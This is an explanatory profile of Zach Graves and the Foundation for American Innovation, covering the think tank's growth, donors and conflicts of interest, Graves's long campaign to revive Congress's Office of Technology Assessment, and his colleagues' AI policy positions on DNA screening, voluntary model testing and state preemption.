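# Zach Graves and the Foundation for American Innovation on technology and AI policy

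## Who is Zach Graves, and what is the Foundation for American Innovation?

Zach Graves is an American technology policy researcher and the president and chief executive of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank in Washington. FAI began in Silicon Valley as Lincoln Labs, a meeting place for conservative and libertarian technology workers, later became Lincoln Network, and took its present name in 2023. Its staff write reports, testify before Congress, train people who work on policy, and build software. Their subjects range from artificial intelligence and chip exports to nuclear power and fraud in federal spending. Graves's own research has mostly been about government itself, especially how Congress could have its own technical experts. Since he took over in 2022, FAI's revenue has multiplied and AI has become a top priority.

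### Graves's career

Graves came to technology policy from the humanities. FAI's biography, *Zach Graves*, lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of California, Davis, and a master's in aesthetics and politics from the California Institute of the Arts. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political organizations and their staff, lists early communications jobs as director of communications at America's Future Foundation and manager of new media at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank. He then moved into policy work at the R Street Institute, which favors free markets and limited government. R Street's page, *Zach Graves*, credits him with founding its technology and innovation department, which he also directed.

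Neither R Street nor FAI dates these jobs, or his move to Lincoln Network as head of policy. On December 12, 2021, co-founder Garrett Johnson announced in *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team* (2021) that Graves, its "longtime head of policy", would take over as executive director for the new year. Johnson and co-founder Aaron Ginn kept their board seats but left the daily work to start a company. Graves was still executive director on August 11, 2025, when FAI announced a new hire in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). He signed FAI's letter to supporters for the third quarter of 2025 as president and CEO. The letter describes a November 13 gala as upcoming, so his title changed between August 11 and that date.

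Graves also holds several outside posts, according to the National Security Institute's page *Zach Graves*. He is a senior fellow at the institute, which is part of George Mason University's law school, and treasurer of the board of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that often works with FAI. He is also a member of the Polaris Council, which advises the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, on science and technology. Graves has also urged Congress to strengthen the GAO's technology team.

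### From Lincoln Labs to FAI

Fortune's *Silicon Valley's conservatives try to up their game* (2014) described the organization near its start. Three young technology workers had founded it as LincolnLabs the year before, for people the article called "conservatarians", a blend of conservatives and libertarians. They held meet-ups and hackathons, argued for low spending and small government, worried about surveillance by the National Security Agency and mostly avoided social issues. Getting a couple of hundred conservatives into one room in San Francisco counted as a victory. "No one thought these people existed," said Ginn. FAI gives its founding year as 2014, but Johnson's remark in December 2021 about "the past eight years" of work fits Fortune's date of 2013 better.

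By the time Graves took charge, Lincoln Network had a product studio and a policy team, and had held events with guests such as the investor Peter Thiel. In his letter, Johnson named liberty in the "digital public square", open protocols and Web3, and China's use of technology for repression as the most pressing issues, but did not include artificial intelligence.

It did not appear in the announcement of the new name on April 25, 2023, either. In *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, Graves and Johnson (2023) explained each word of the name. "Foundation" meant that the group had outgrown its first purpose, hosting events between two worlds that misunderstood each other, and now saw itself as a hub with its own research and products. "American" stood for optimism, in opposition to digital authoritarianism abroad and pessimism about technology at home. "Innovation"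 covered policy and governance as well as machines, and included a willingness to challenge "stagnant industries and old orthodoxies". They wanted the name to appeal to technologists, policymakers, founders and "politicos", and said the mission would continue.

The Foundation for American Innovation's About page now describes it as "refounded in 2023", though it changed more over the following three years than it did in April 2023. In FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023* (2023), Graves still devoted considerable space to product work that dated from its years as Lincoln Network. The leading product was Schoolahoop, a website that helps parents choose schools, which he said about 10 percent of Florida parents with children in kindergarten through twelfth grade had used. FAI also had a site on school spending and a platform for funding improvements to Bitcoin. Its researchers were working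 on Chinese-made port cranes, drones and purchases of farmland. AI was a modest part of FAI's work, and in July 2023 it held an invitation-only symposium in Washington on conservative views of AI regulation.

The balance had shifted by January 2026. *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) listed the foundation's four largest policy areas by funding as artificial intelligence, technology and telecommunications, American governance, and energy and infrastructure, and did not mention the school products. The main audience had changed too. Lincoln Labs helped conservatives in the technology industry find one another, while FAI, whose offices are a short walk from the Capitol, now mainly tries to influence the people who write and carry out federal policy. Graves was involved at each stage, first as head of policy, then as one of the people behind the renaming and as the executive in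 charge afterward.

### Growth, fellowships and a lobbying arm

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) took in just over $500,000 in its first operating year, $5 million in 2024 and about $20 million in 2025, though the 2025 figure is preliminary and unaudited. It ended 2025 with more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows, who write under its name while working elsewhere. In FAI's last letter of 2025, Graves reported that headcount had nearly tripled within the year and that the staff had published more than 300 pieces. He wrote that "the scrappy outsider phase is over" and that FAI aimed to become "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future".

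FAI spends part of the new money on training. In mid-2025 it started the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, a part-time course in Washington for early- and mid-career professionals. The first 20 fellows came from think tanks, government, industry and academia and spent six weeks on seminars, simulations and a weekend retreat. Two of them soon took AI jobs at the White House. FAI has since lengthened the course to eight weeks and was midway through a third round, again with 20 fellows, when Graves wrote FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). FAI also runs the AI Policy Leadership Network with the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The network brings together almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry for private dinners and a trip to meet AI developers in San Francisco.

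FAI also has a sister organization, FAI Action, which launched in March 2026 to work on energy and AI policy. FAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so gifts to it are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much it may lobby. FAI Action is a separate 501(c)(4) organization that may lobby far more, but gifts to it are not deductible as charitable contributions. Graves announced FAI Action in FAI's letter for the first quarter of 2026. Representative Josh Harder was one of the speakers at its launch party, and Graves wrote in the same letter that FAI's research had contributed to a bill Harder sponsored on energy and construction permits.

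The press noticed the change in 2025. Inc. profiled FAI under the headline "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right". According to FAI's summary of its coverage, Politico described the foundation as a major force influencing the federal government's AI agenda. FAI has an interest in repeating such praise, but the White House hires and the speakers at its November 2025 gala also suggest that it has influence. The speakers included the energy secretary, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and the director of the Office of Personnel Management.

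### Who pays

Foundations and nonprofits supply 56 percent of FAI's funding, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. If those shares apply to all 2025 revenue, industry and venture capital gave about $6 million that year, more than FAI's total income in 2024. More than 150 donors contributed, with a median gift of $25,000 and an average of $145,000. A minority of large donors therefore supplied most of the money, and the smaller half of the donors gave at most about a tenth of the total.

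FAI names OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among its corporate supporters and event sponsors, along with the venture capital firm a16z, a large investor in technology start-ups. The list includes most of the leading American developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. FAI does not list how much each company gave. Several of these developers, which have a great deal at stake in federal policy, also helped sponsor the 2025 gala, where federal officials spoke. FAI presents this as a strength, saying it brings together people who are rarely in the same room.

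FAI raises concerns about conflicts of interest because its staff advise the government on how to treat companies that help pay their salaries. In *The Most Important Think Tanks for Tech to Know*, which includes FAI, Julia Black of The Information observed that many of the new technology think tanks have direct ties to the industry through their funding and boards, while producing proposals that would deeply affect it. Some of FAI's work also coincides with a supporter's interests. Its general counsel, Tim Hwang, filed a brief in 2025 backing Anthropic in a copyright case, and another in 2026 supporting the company against the Department of War.

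Such cases do not show that donations led to the briefs, and some of FAI's other work has gone against donors' interests. In late 2025 Luke Hogg, then FAI's director of technology and telecommunications policy, published a study of American companies' complicity in China's surveillance state. It included scorecards on Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm, all of them FAI supporters or subsidiaries of one. FAI's funders also have different priorities. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both on FAI's list of supporters, are major funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI, and their concerns differ a good deal from those of a venture capital firm. Giving Green's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) explains that a climate funder supports FAI's work on permits because the think tank reaches policymakers and industries that environmental groups often do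 not.

FAI's own answer rests partly on disclosure. It posts its tax filings and names many supporters, though some individuals remain anonymous. It also says that its donors pay for lasting policy results and not for "performative donor service". Its firmest rule bars money from any foreign government and from any entity with substantial ties to a country on the US list of foreign adversaries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela). The policy cites TikTok, Huawei, Tencent and DJI as examples of foreign influence spending. The rule protects FAI's work on China from suspicion of foreign funding, but it doesn't cover American AI companies, which raise harder questions.

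### The open voice policy

FAI lets its staff hold their own views, endorse positions, talk to the media and openly disagree with one another, as long as this is consistent with its "work, values, and mission". Many other think tanks have a one-voice policy, under which staff defend a common line in public. FAI as an institution "generally does not take positions". When the team grew in the spring of 2025, Graves told supporters in that quarter's letter to expect a broader range of views and said that FAI embraced the debate.

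A report on FAI's website is therefore evidence of what its author thinks, but only weak evidence of what Graves or anyone else there thinks. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and in 2023 Graves wrote that "institutional priorities" had made their way into spending bills. His letters also list new laws and executive orders that match what individual staff members had recommended. This is awkward because FAI can share the credit when a staff member's idea succeeds without having committed to it beforehand.

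The policy is a good safeguard against donor influence in one respect, since an author doesn't need to clear a conclusion with colleagues who would prefer a different one. It does less to protect earlier choices, such as whom to hire and which projects get funded.

### Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball

Two of Graves's colleagues have written much of the AI work FAI is known for. Samuel Hammond, an economist, had joined FAI by the summer of 2023, when he published "AI and Leviathan" in his newsletter *Second Best*. The series of essays is about what AI might do to government and other institutions. Hammond was FAI's chief economist by the spring of 2025, and by the spring of 2026 he was also director of AI policy, a post Sophia Brown-Heidenreich had held until at least early that year.

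Dean Ball has moved between government, FAI and industry. He had worked at the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and the Mercatus Center, and writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. In 2025 he served as senior policy advisor for AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July. His office led the work on the plan, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directed the office during that work, had sat on FAI's board in 2023. Ball became a senior fellow at FAI in August 2025. Graves said he was thrilled to have him "rejoin the team", so the two had worked together before.

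Dean Ball stayed on FAI's staff for less than a year. On June 18, 2026, Graves and Max Bodach, FAI's executive vice president, announced that Ball would start at OpenAI on July 6 and remain a non-resident senior fellow at FAI (*Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, Graves and Bodach, 2026). They called the change "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit". In his letter for the same quarter, Graves matched five federal actions, including a White House order on testing frontier models, to arguments Ball had made before he joined OpenAI. Anything Ball has published as an FAI fellow since July 2026 comes from an employee of a company that such policies govern and that also supports FAI.

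## Why does Graves want Congress to have its own technology experts?

Graves thinks that without its own technical staff, Congress has to rely on people with a stake in its decisions, such as companies, advocacy groups and the federal agencies it is supposed to oversee. Since 2018 he has argued that Congress should bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised it on science and technology until 1995, or build something like it. He has written most of this work with others, mainly Kevin Kosar, a former analyst at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and Daniel Schuman, who campaigns for transparency and a stronger Congress.

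### How OTA worked, and why Congress closed it

Congress created OTA in 1972 to get "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The agency's main product was the technology assessment, a study of what a technology might do and what Congress could do about it. Graves and Schuman describe the process in *Fact Sheet* (2019). Most studies began with a request from a committee chair, which a board of six Republicans and six Democrats, split evenly between the House and Senate, decided whether to approve. OTA's staff then brought in outside experts, reviewed the research and wrote a book-length report, which took 18 months on average. The report compared the likely effects of different policies but didn't recommend one. Staff also helped congressional aides informally, which Graves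 and Schuman consider at least as important as the reports.

OTA produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In *Reviving Expertise in a Populist Age*, Graves and Mills point to a 1985 OTA report that found the law had no framework for protecting "electronic mail". Congress extended privacy protections to electronic communications the next year.

Graves also repeats some large savings claims made by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who defended OTA in the Senate in 1995. Grassley credited OTA with saving $368 million on Social Security computers and helping to save $60 billion on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal energy program. Others also opposed that program, so OTA may deserve credit for only part of the $60 billion. But Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, count the full amount when they calculate that OTA's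 savings would cover its costs for several thousand years.

They attribute OTA's closure mainly to symbolism. In 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, on a platform that included cutting committee staff by a third. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies before demanding deeper cuts elsewhere, and OTA was small and had few users beyond committee chairs. David Mason of the conservative Heritage Foundation told a House hearing that it did "good work and useful work" but should be closed anyway. Some Republicans also resented OTA's criticism of President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense plan. The vote didn't split strictly along party lines, though, and Democratic Senator Harry Reid called the agency "a luxury". Congress cut off the money in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the agency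 just by funding it.

### "Bring in the Nerds"

In January 2018, while he was at R Street, Graves made the case for Congress to have its own technology experts in *Bring in the Nerds* (Graves and Kosar, 2018). The title comes from Jason Chaffetz, a Republican congressman who complained in 2011 that Congress was about to reconfigure the internet without consulting any nerds.

Graves and Kosar first argue that new technology alarms people, and that alarmed legislators may pass bad laws that hold back useful inventions for decades. They give three examples: the 2011 online piracy bills, which a former homeland security official said would undermine internet security; a 2016 encryption bill that specialists called technically illiterate; and bills on self-driving vehicles that left out trucks after unions lobbied over jobs.

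Congress also has too few people who could spot such problems. Few members have worked in science or technology, so they depend on their staff. About 40 percent of Capitol Hill staff were under 24, turnover was high, and half of all congressional staff worked outside Washington, mostly on local matters. The agencies that support Congress had also lost staff since the late 1970s, with 22 percent fewer at CRS and 40 percent fewer at the GAO, Congress's auditor. Congress therefore got its technical information from federal agencies and outside groups, each with its own slant, and had trouble checking what they told it.

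The evidence on staffing is stronger than the examples of legislation. The piracy and encryption bills both failed after engineers and companies objected, so outside expertise did reach Congress in time. The exemption for trucks looks more like successful lobbying than ignorance. But in their 2020 paper, Graves and Schuman found that House committees went from 1,947 staff in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996, a fall of a third. The GAO lost a fifth of its staff over the same period and kept shrinking.

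Graves and Kosar spent much of the paper on conservative objections. On cost, they noted that OTA's last budget was $22 million, while the GAO was spending over $555 million a year by 2017. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, had proposed restarting OTA with only $2.5 million. That is about 7 percent of the old budget after inflation, too little to do the work that Graves and Kosar praised.

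Graves and Kosar responded to concerns about bias by arguing that OTA had reformed itself. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, dismissed 15 percent of the staff and rebuilt the agency around neutrality, and 48 House Republicans later voted to save it. Graves and Kosar also suggested letting each party's leaders choose that party's board members.

Graves and Kosar called the worry that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would encourage federal intervention reasonable in some ways. OTA's staff wrote in 1993 that its policy options may have favored federal action over market solutions. Graves and Kosar replied that good analysis can also calm a panic or expose a wasteful program, but they did not show which effect had been larger.

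On duplication, they argued that no other body did the same job. The GAO mostly audits, and CRS mostly summarizes existing research. The National Academies do produce similar studies, but they are outside Congress and earn their money from contracts with federal agencies.

### A second office alongside the GAO's

The duplication argument became harder to make in January 2019, when the GAO launched its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). The team grew out of a pilot Congress had funded with $500,000 for 2002. STAA started with 49 staff, planned to reach 70 within the year, and expected it might need 140, as many as OTA had at its peak. It spent a little under half of its resources on technology assessment.

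In their 2020 paper for Harvard's Ash Center, Graves and Schuman considered whether Congress should build up STAA, revive a reformed OTA, or do both. They preferred to do both. STAA would study federal programs and spending, while a small new Technology Assessment Service would study emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies.

Graves and Schuman doubted that an audit agency could do everything. The GAO is good at finding out whether a program works and what it costs, but assessing gene editing also involves ethics and public values, where an auditor's habits help less. The GAO had also done little to develop its technology assessments for many years, and other parts of the agency might resist an ambitious new team. Graves and Schuman acknowledged that expanding STAA alone was the more cautious choice, and that having two offices was riskier but could achieve more.

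Most of their procedural changes would make the new office faster, more open to ordinary members and harder to block:

- The board would mainly advise, and the director would decide which studies to do. Only impeachment or a joint resolution of both chambers could remove the director.
- Leaders of both parties would choose board members, and the heads of three science and commerce committees would get seats automatically, along with their counterparts from the other party.
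- A request signed by about 10 percent of a chamber could rank with one from a committee leader.
- Staff would write shorter reports alongside the long ones, and the director could commission some studies looking 10 or 20 years ahead.
- The law would tell the office to consider ethics and to identify "light-touch policy approaches" and market-based solutions.

Some of these changes have drawbacks. Members with less control over an office have less reason to defend it, and Graves and Schuman pointed out that OTA's strongest Republican supporters had served on its board. The "light-touch" clause would reassure conservatives, but it would write a policy preference into the mandate of an office that is supposed to be neutral.

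They suggested that if the Senate refused to join, the House could set up its own service by simple resolution, though it would have to renew the service in every new Congress.

### Experts who advise and experts who decide

Many conservatives fear that more experts in government means rule by experts. Graves and M. Anthony Mills answered them in their 2019 essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. In their view experts become dangerous when they hold power without answering to voters, and that already happens in the executive branch. The federal government employs about 300,000 people in technical and scientific occupations, while Congress had two scientists and eleven engineers among its members. Lacking expertise, Congress has a reason to leave hard technical questions to agencies whose staff voters can't remove. (The body that tests frontier AI models for the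 government, CAISI, is also in the executive branch.)

OTA's experts, by contrast, worked for elected members and made no decisions themselves. Graves and Mills compared OTA to the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress its own figures to set against those of the White House. They also faulted OTA for presenting its work as free of values, and wanted a new office to openly discuss the values behind each option.

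The essay is persuasive about who should employ experts, but less so about why Congress gives power away. Graves and Mills quote Senator Ben Sasse's remark that Congress had delegated more authority every year for the past century. That century includes OTA's entire existence, so a shortage of technical advice can't be the main cause. A few months later, Graves and Schuman more modestly called a new office "necessary but not sufficient", because party leaders had taken over many decisions that committees once made, and the committees had fewer senior staff to use a long report.

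### The case against a new OTA

The strongest evidence against reviving OTA came from a study that Graves had helped bring about. Members of Congress and outside groups had asked for better technical advice, as Graves had in testimony. In 2018 Congress ordered a review, and CRS hired the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) to conduct it. NAPA recommended in the fall of 2019 that Congress mainly strengthen what it had. It called for faster help from CRS, a stronger STAA, and a small new office under a science adviser, who would help committees hire specialists and watch for emerging issues.

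Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, published an essay that year against a new OTA, drawing on NAPA's findings. Congressional staff had told NAPA that OTA's reports "were not critical parts" of how Congress deliberated and made decisions. If so, a new agency might be useful but easy to cut, as the old one was. Graves can point to laws that OTA influenced, such as the one on email privacy. Those examples don't refute the staff, since an agency can greatly influence a few laws without mattering much to most.

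Graves and Schuman criticized NAPA for presuming that STAA would do most of the work, analyzing CRS poorly, and not explaining how to divide the money. But they adopted parts of its plan, including a single point of contact for outside scientists. A passage from a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing supports their view that existing staff are not enough. The committee already employed many people with doctorates, but "committee staff are not a replacement for OTA", and much of the outside advice it received came from people with a particular point of view.

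The blog essay also raised objections that NAPA did not. Its author predicted a revolving door between OTA and the technology industry, and cited research suggesting that more information can make legislators overconfident. The author argued that technology now moves too fast for detailed laws in any case, so Congress should encourage companies to write and enforce voluntary standards.

Graves and Kosar argued in 2018 that OTA's wide range of subjects and academic staff made capture by one industry unlikely. The narrower office that Graves proposed two years later would mostly study private technology and would be more exposed to industry influence. It is fair to complain that studies taking 18 months are too slow, and the shorter reports would help. Congress would still need advice under voluntary standards, because it would have to judge whether they worked. Without its own experts, it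 would have to ask the companies that wrote them.

### Staff, pay and House rules

Graves and Schuman also want more senior science and technology posts on committees, in members' offices and at CRS and the GAO, because a new office would be of little use to overworked generalists. They suggested that STAA might recruit better with its own pay scale, and that a new assessment office could lend staff to committees for single projects. Graves and Kosar had earlier complained that CRS invested little in training its analysts and was unlikely to let them spend time in industry. These changes would cost money, and Graves and Schuman blamed Congress for underfunding itself. A 10 percent increase in its own budget for 2020 would have been $480 million, but the House and Senate appropriations committees approved increases of about 4 and 5 percent.

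Graves also works on the rules of the House, which the majority sets at the start of every Congress without needing the Senate's agreement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Renovating the People's House*, written for the Congress that began in January 2025, is part of a series that goes back a decade. Graves issued it with Schuman, and its proposals ranged from how the House selects committees to ethics, according to FedManager's *Improving Congress*. The foundation's *Modernizing the People's House* similarly argues that a new Congress is a chance to adopt technology that makes the House more efficient and transparent, as the House has done since the telegraph.

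### What Congress has done

Congress has come close to reviving OTA but hasn't done so. Takano's 2017 amendment to fund it failed by 45 votes, with some senior Republicans in favor. In July 2019, a bipartisan House committee on modernizing Congress unanimously recommended reviving it. The House then put $6 million for OTA into its 2020 spending bill, but the Senate preferred to back STAA, and OTA stayed closed. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025.

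The alternative was vulnerable too. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to the GAO, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law (CSRL), which campaigns for OTA's return. The spending law Congress passed that November instead kept the GAO's budget roughly level. Still, the episode strengthens Graves and Schuman's argument against putting all of Congress's technology assessment in one agency. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a draft bill from July 2026 that would make STAA more secure by writing it into law. The commission was then still looking for sponsors in both chambers.

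Interest in OTA itself revived in the fall of 2026, largely because of AI. Tudor (2026) argued for restoring it in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic. That October, the Foundation for American Innovation published a new fact sheet on OTA by Graves, along with proposals for House rules for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

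On October 29, Takano and four colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. In U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), co-sponsor Sean Casten said he could judge energy technologies but lacked that expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the office would coordinate with the GAO and CRS to avoid duplicate work, borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year, and answer questions within two weeks.

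The two-week deadline responds to the old complaint about slowness, but Graves and Schuman warned in 2020 that an office that focused too much on quick answers would lose authority and duplicate CRS. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) stresses that, for the office to survive, members must also get into the habit of bringing it their questions early. The bill includes no money, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by the start of January 2027.

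## How do Graves and his colleagues think AI should be regulated, and by whom?

Graves has written little about AI regulation himself. In the clearest statement he has signed, an open letter from June 2026, he asks Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, partly because AI may help people make biological weapons. On broader questions, such as whether Washington should license AI models or override state AI laws, FAI's arguments come mainly from two of his colleagues, Dean Ball and Samuel Hammond. Both want the federal government to find out what the most capable models can do. Ball mostly fears that government will regulate badly, while Hammond fears that it will be too slow and weak to cope.

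### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can order custom-made DNA online, which speeds up vaccine development and basic research, but someone with the right sequences could also use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. Graves led the letter with Ball and Josh Wentzel, an FAI senior fellow who works on biosecurity. Under its proposal, published in full in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), sellers would have to check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate before shipping. They would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace an attack even if each sequence looked harmless alone. Makers of the machines that print DNA inside a lab would have to screen too.

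The signers write that AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about lab procedures in the virologists' own specialties, but they call the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed". They worry mainly that attackers who now lack the knowledge to make a weapon may soon be able to get it much more easily. They add that the case for screening doesn't depend on any view of AI, since scientists and governments have recognized it for decades.

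The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed. So did executives of DNA companies and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*. According to *Open Letter* (2026) in the biotechnology publication GEN, screening attracts such a wide group because many people see it as both pro-AI and pro-safety. Fortune (2026) observed that the AI executives wanted safeguards against a threat their own technology had helped create. The request would place little burden on their companies, because the new duties would fall on the DNA industry.

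Many large DNA companies already screen, so a mandate would mostly burden competitors that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the problems facing screening policy. That is a good reason to keep DNA companies from writing the standards, but not to reject screening, which would also benefit the public.

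Congress had not passed a screening law by mid-November 2026, although bipartisan bills were pending in both chambers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy issued on November 5 that takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The federal standards agency, NIST, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, which partly addresses the worry about capture.

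The policy leaves out privately funded labs and companies, so a supplier that serves only them can still skip screening. The policy originated in an earlier executive order, not the letter, and the White House issued it 15 months after that order's deadline. The letter may have added pressure, but its main request was for a law that covers everyone.

The letter's signers also ask states to consider their own DNA screening requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines, so that the country gets a consistent standard. Graves has therefore endorsed state action on at least one AI-related risk, provided that states follow a common model. This one sentence in the letter is too little evidence to infer his general view of federal preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law.

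### What Ball and Hammond want from government

Ball describes himself as a regulation skeptic and a techno-optimist, but he doesn't assume technology always turns out well. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that people were better off as hunter-gatherers than after the agricultural revolution. He opposes most AI regulation because he fears it would lock society into a bad arrangement and help "bring about the world that we do not want".

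Ball also takes seriously the possibility of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025, says in summary that Ball prefers "robust" steps that people are unlikely to regret whatever happens. Ball thinks many measures against catastrophic risk would also make ordinary products more reliable and reduce present harms, such as AI's part in some teenage suicides. DNA screening is a clear example of a robust step, since it would guard against misuse even if AI never helped an attacker.

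Ball wants developers of frontier models to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test the models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities before release, under voluntary agreements. He opposes what he calls an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve each model as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The headline of his 2026 essay in The Economist summarizes his position as "No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch".

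Voluntary testing can start without a new law, and it lets the government learn what to look for before it writes rules. But a developer can refuse testing, or release a model despite a worrying result. Ball's approach therefore works best while there are only a few leading developers and they all want good relations with Washington.

Federal policy came close to his design in 2026. That spring CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and so had agreements with all five leading American labs. A White House order then set up a voluntary review of frontier models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that the order created a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and made "trusted partners" from industry eligible for early access. One of the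 fellows wants independent assessment and published criteria for choosing those partners.

In practice, the system soon looked less voluntary. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in a paper on frontier rules that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). That is close to the power Ball wanted to deny a licensing agency. Because it lacks the published rules such an agency would normally have, a light touch depends heavily on the restraint of the officials applying it.

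Hammond's first concern is whether the government can keep up with AI. In 2025 he told a House subcommittee that frontier AI was improving rapidly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of his testimony, he wanted the country to move fast to track what models can do, secure its computing power and update its institutions. *The Narrow Path*, the Center for Humane Technology's interview with him, describes a narrow path between "dystopian centralized control" and "uncontrollable chaos". The government could cause the first by overreacting and allow the second by failing to keep up.

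This concern also leads Hammond to support some deregulation. In a late 2025 comment to the White House science office, he argued that spreading existing AI tools through the economy would be essential for defending against misuse. On this view, a rule that keeps a hospital or bank from adopting AI can make it less safe, because attackers will use AI anyway.

Ball and Hammond agree on testing, and neither wants to leave AI entirely to the market, but they differ on which failure is more likely. This difference would matter most if a test found a dangerous capability and the developer wanted to release the model anyway. Under Ball's voluntary agreements, officials would get a warning but have no power to stop the release. Hammond's emphasis on oversight and a capable state fits more easily with giving officials that power, though it doesn't commit him to a licensing agency.

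Some of FAI's newer researchers work on narrower technical questions, according to the foundation's letter for early 2026. Blaine Dillingham, Daniel King and Soham Mehta sent CAISI two proposals on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One would standardize who gets access to advanced hacking capabilities. The other would let people monitor running agents, intervene and report incidents. Such standards could help whether the rules end up voluntary or mandatory.

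### The AI Action Plan

Ball had an unusual chance to put his views into policy during five months in the White House in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Experts* (2026) credits him only with helping to draft it.

Under the plan, released that July, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Institutions with federal research funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, which is the idea behind the November 2026 policy. Federal agencies were to withhold AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, but not to interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. The plan did not specify which laws were prudent, and the White House could not override state laws by itself.

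FAI's staff had been publishing proposals in the same areas before the plan came out. In the spring of 2025, FAI and three other groups released the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of ideas on industry, national security and frontier technology, with contributions from Hammond and several colleagues. The day after the plan's release, Hammond said it reflected several FAI recommendations. FAI repeated his assessment in its next quarterly letter, which Graves signed. These recommendations included tighter export controls on chips, faster permits for data centers, federal land for large AI sites and stronger oversight of frontier companies.

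Stronger oversight fits Hammond's view, and Ball's too if oversight means testing by agreement, though the group mostly wants lighter rules.

### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal bill

While Ball was in the White House, Congress considered a much blunter response to state AI laws. Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on July 1, 2025. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection.

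FAI's Josh Levine had published a paper on the subject with the Cato Institute that spring. He argued that before expanding government's reach over AI, lawmakers should examine which legal tools they already had and how states had regulated other general-purpose technologies. The argument supports restraint by the states, but a state could exercise that restraint without Congress forcing it to.

Some of the strongest opposition to the moratorium came from other conservatives. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, Cochrane (2025) wrote for the Heritage Foundation that the moratorium would sideline states just as AI began to upend American life. He argued that without a comprehensive federal framework, states had to stay free to act. But he did not support every state law, and suggested narrow limits aimed at bills like those of California and Colorado,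 which he thought would impose "doomer AI standards" on the whole country.

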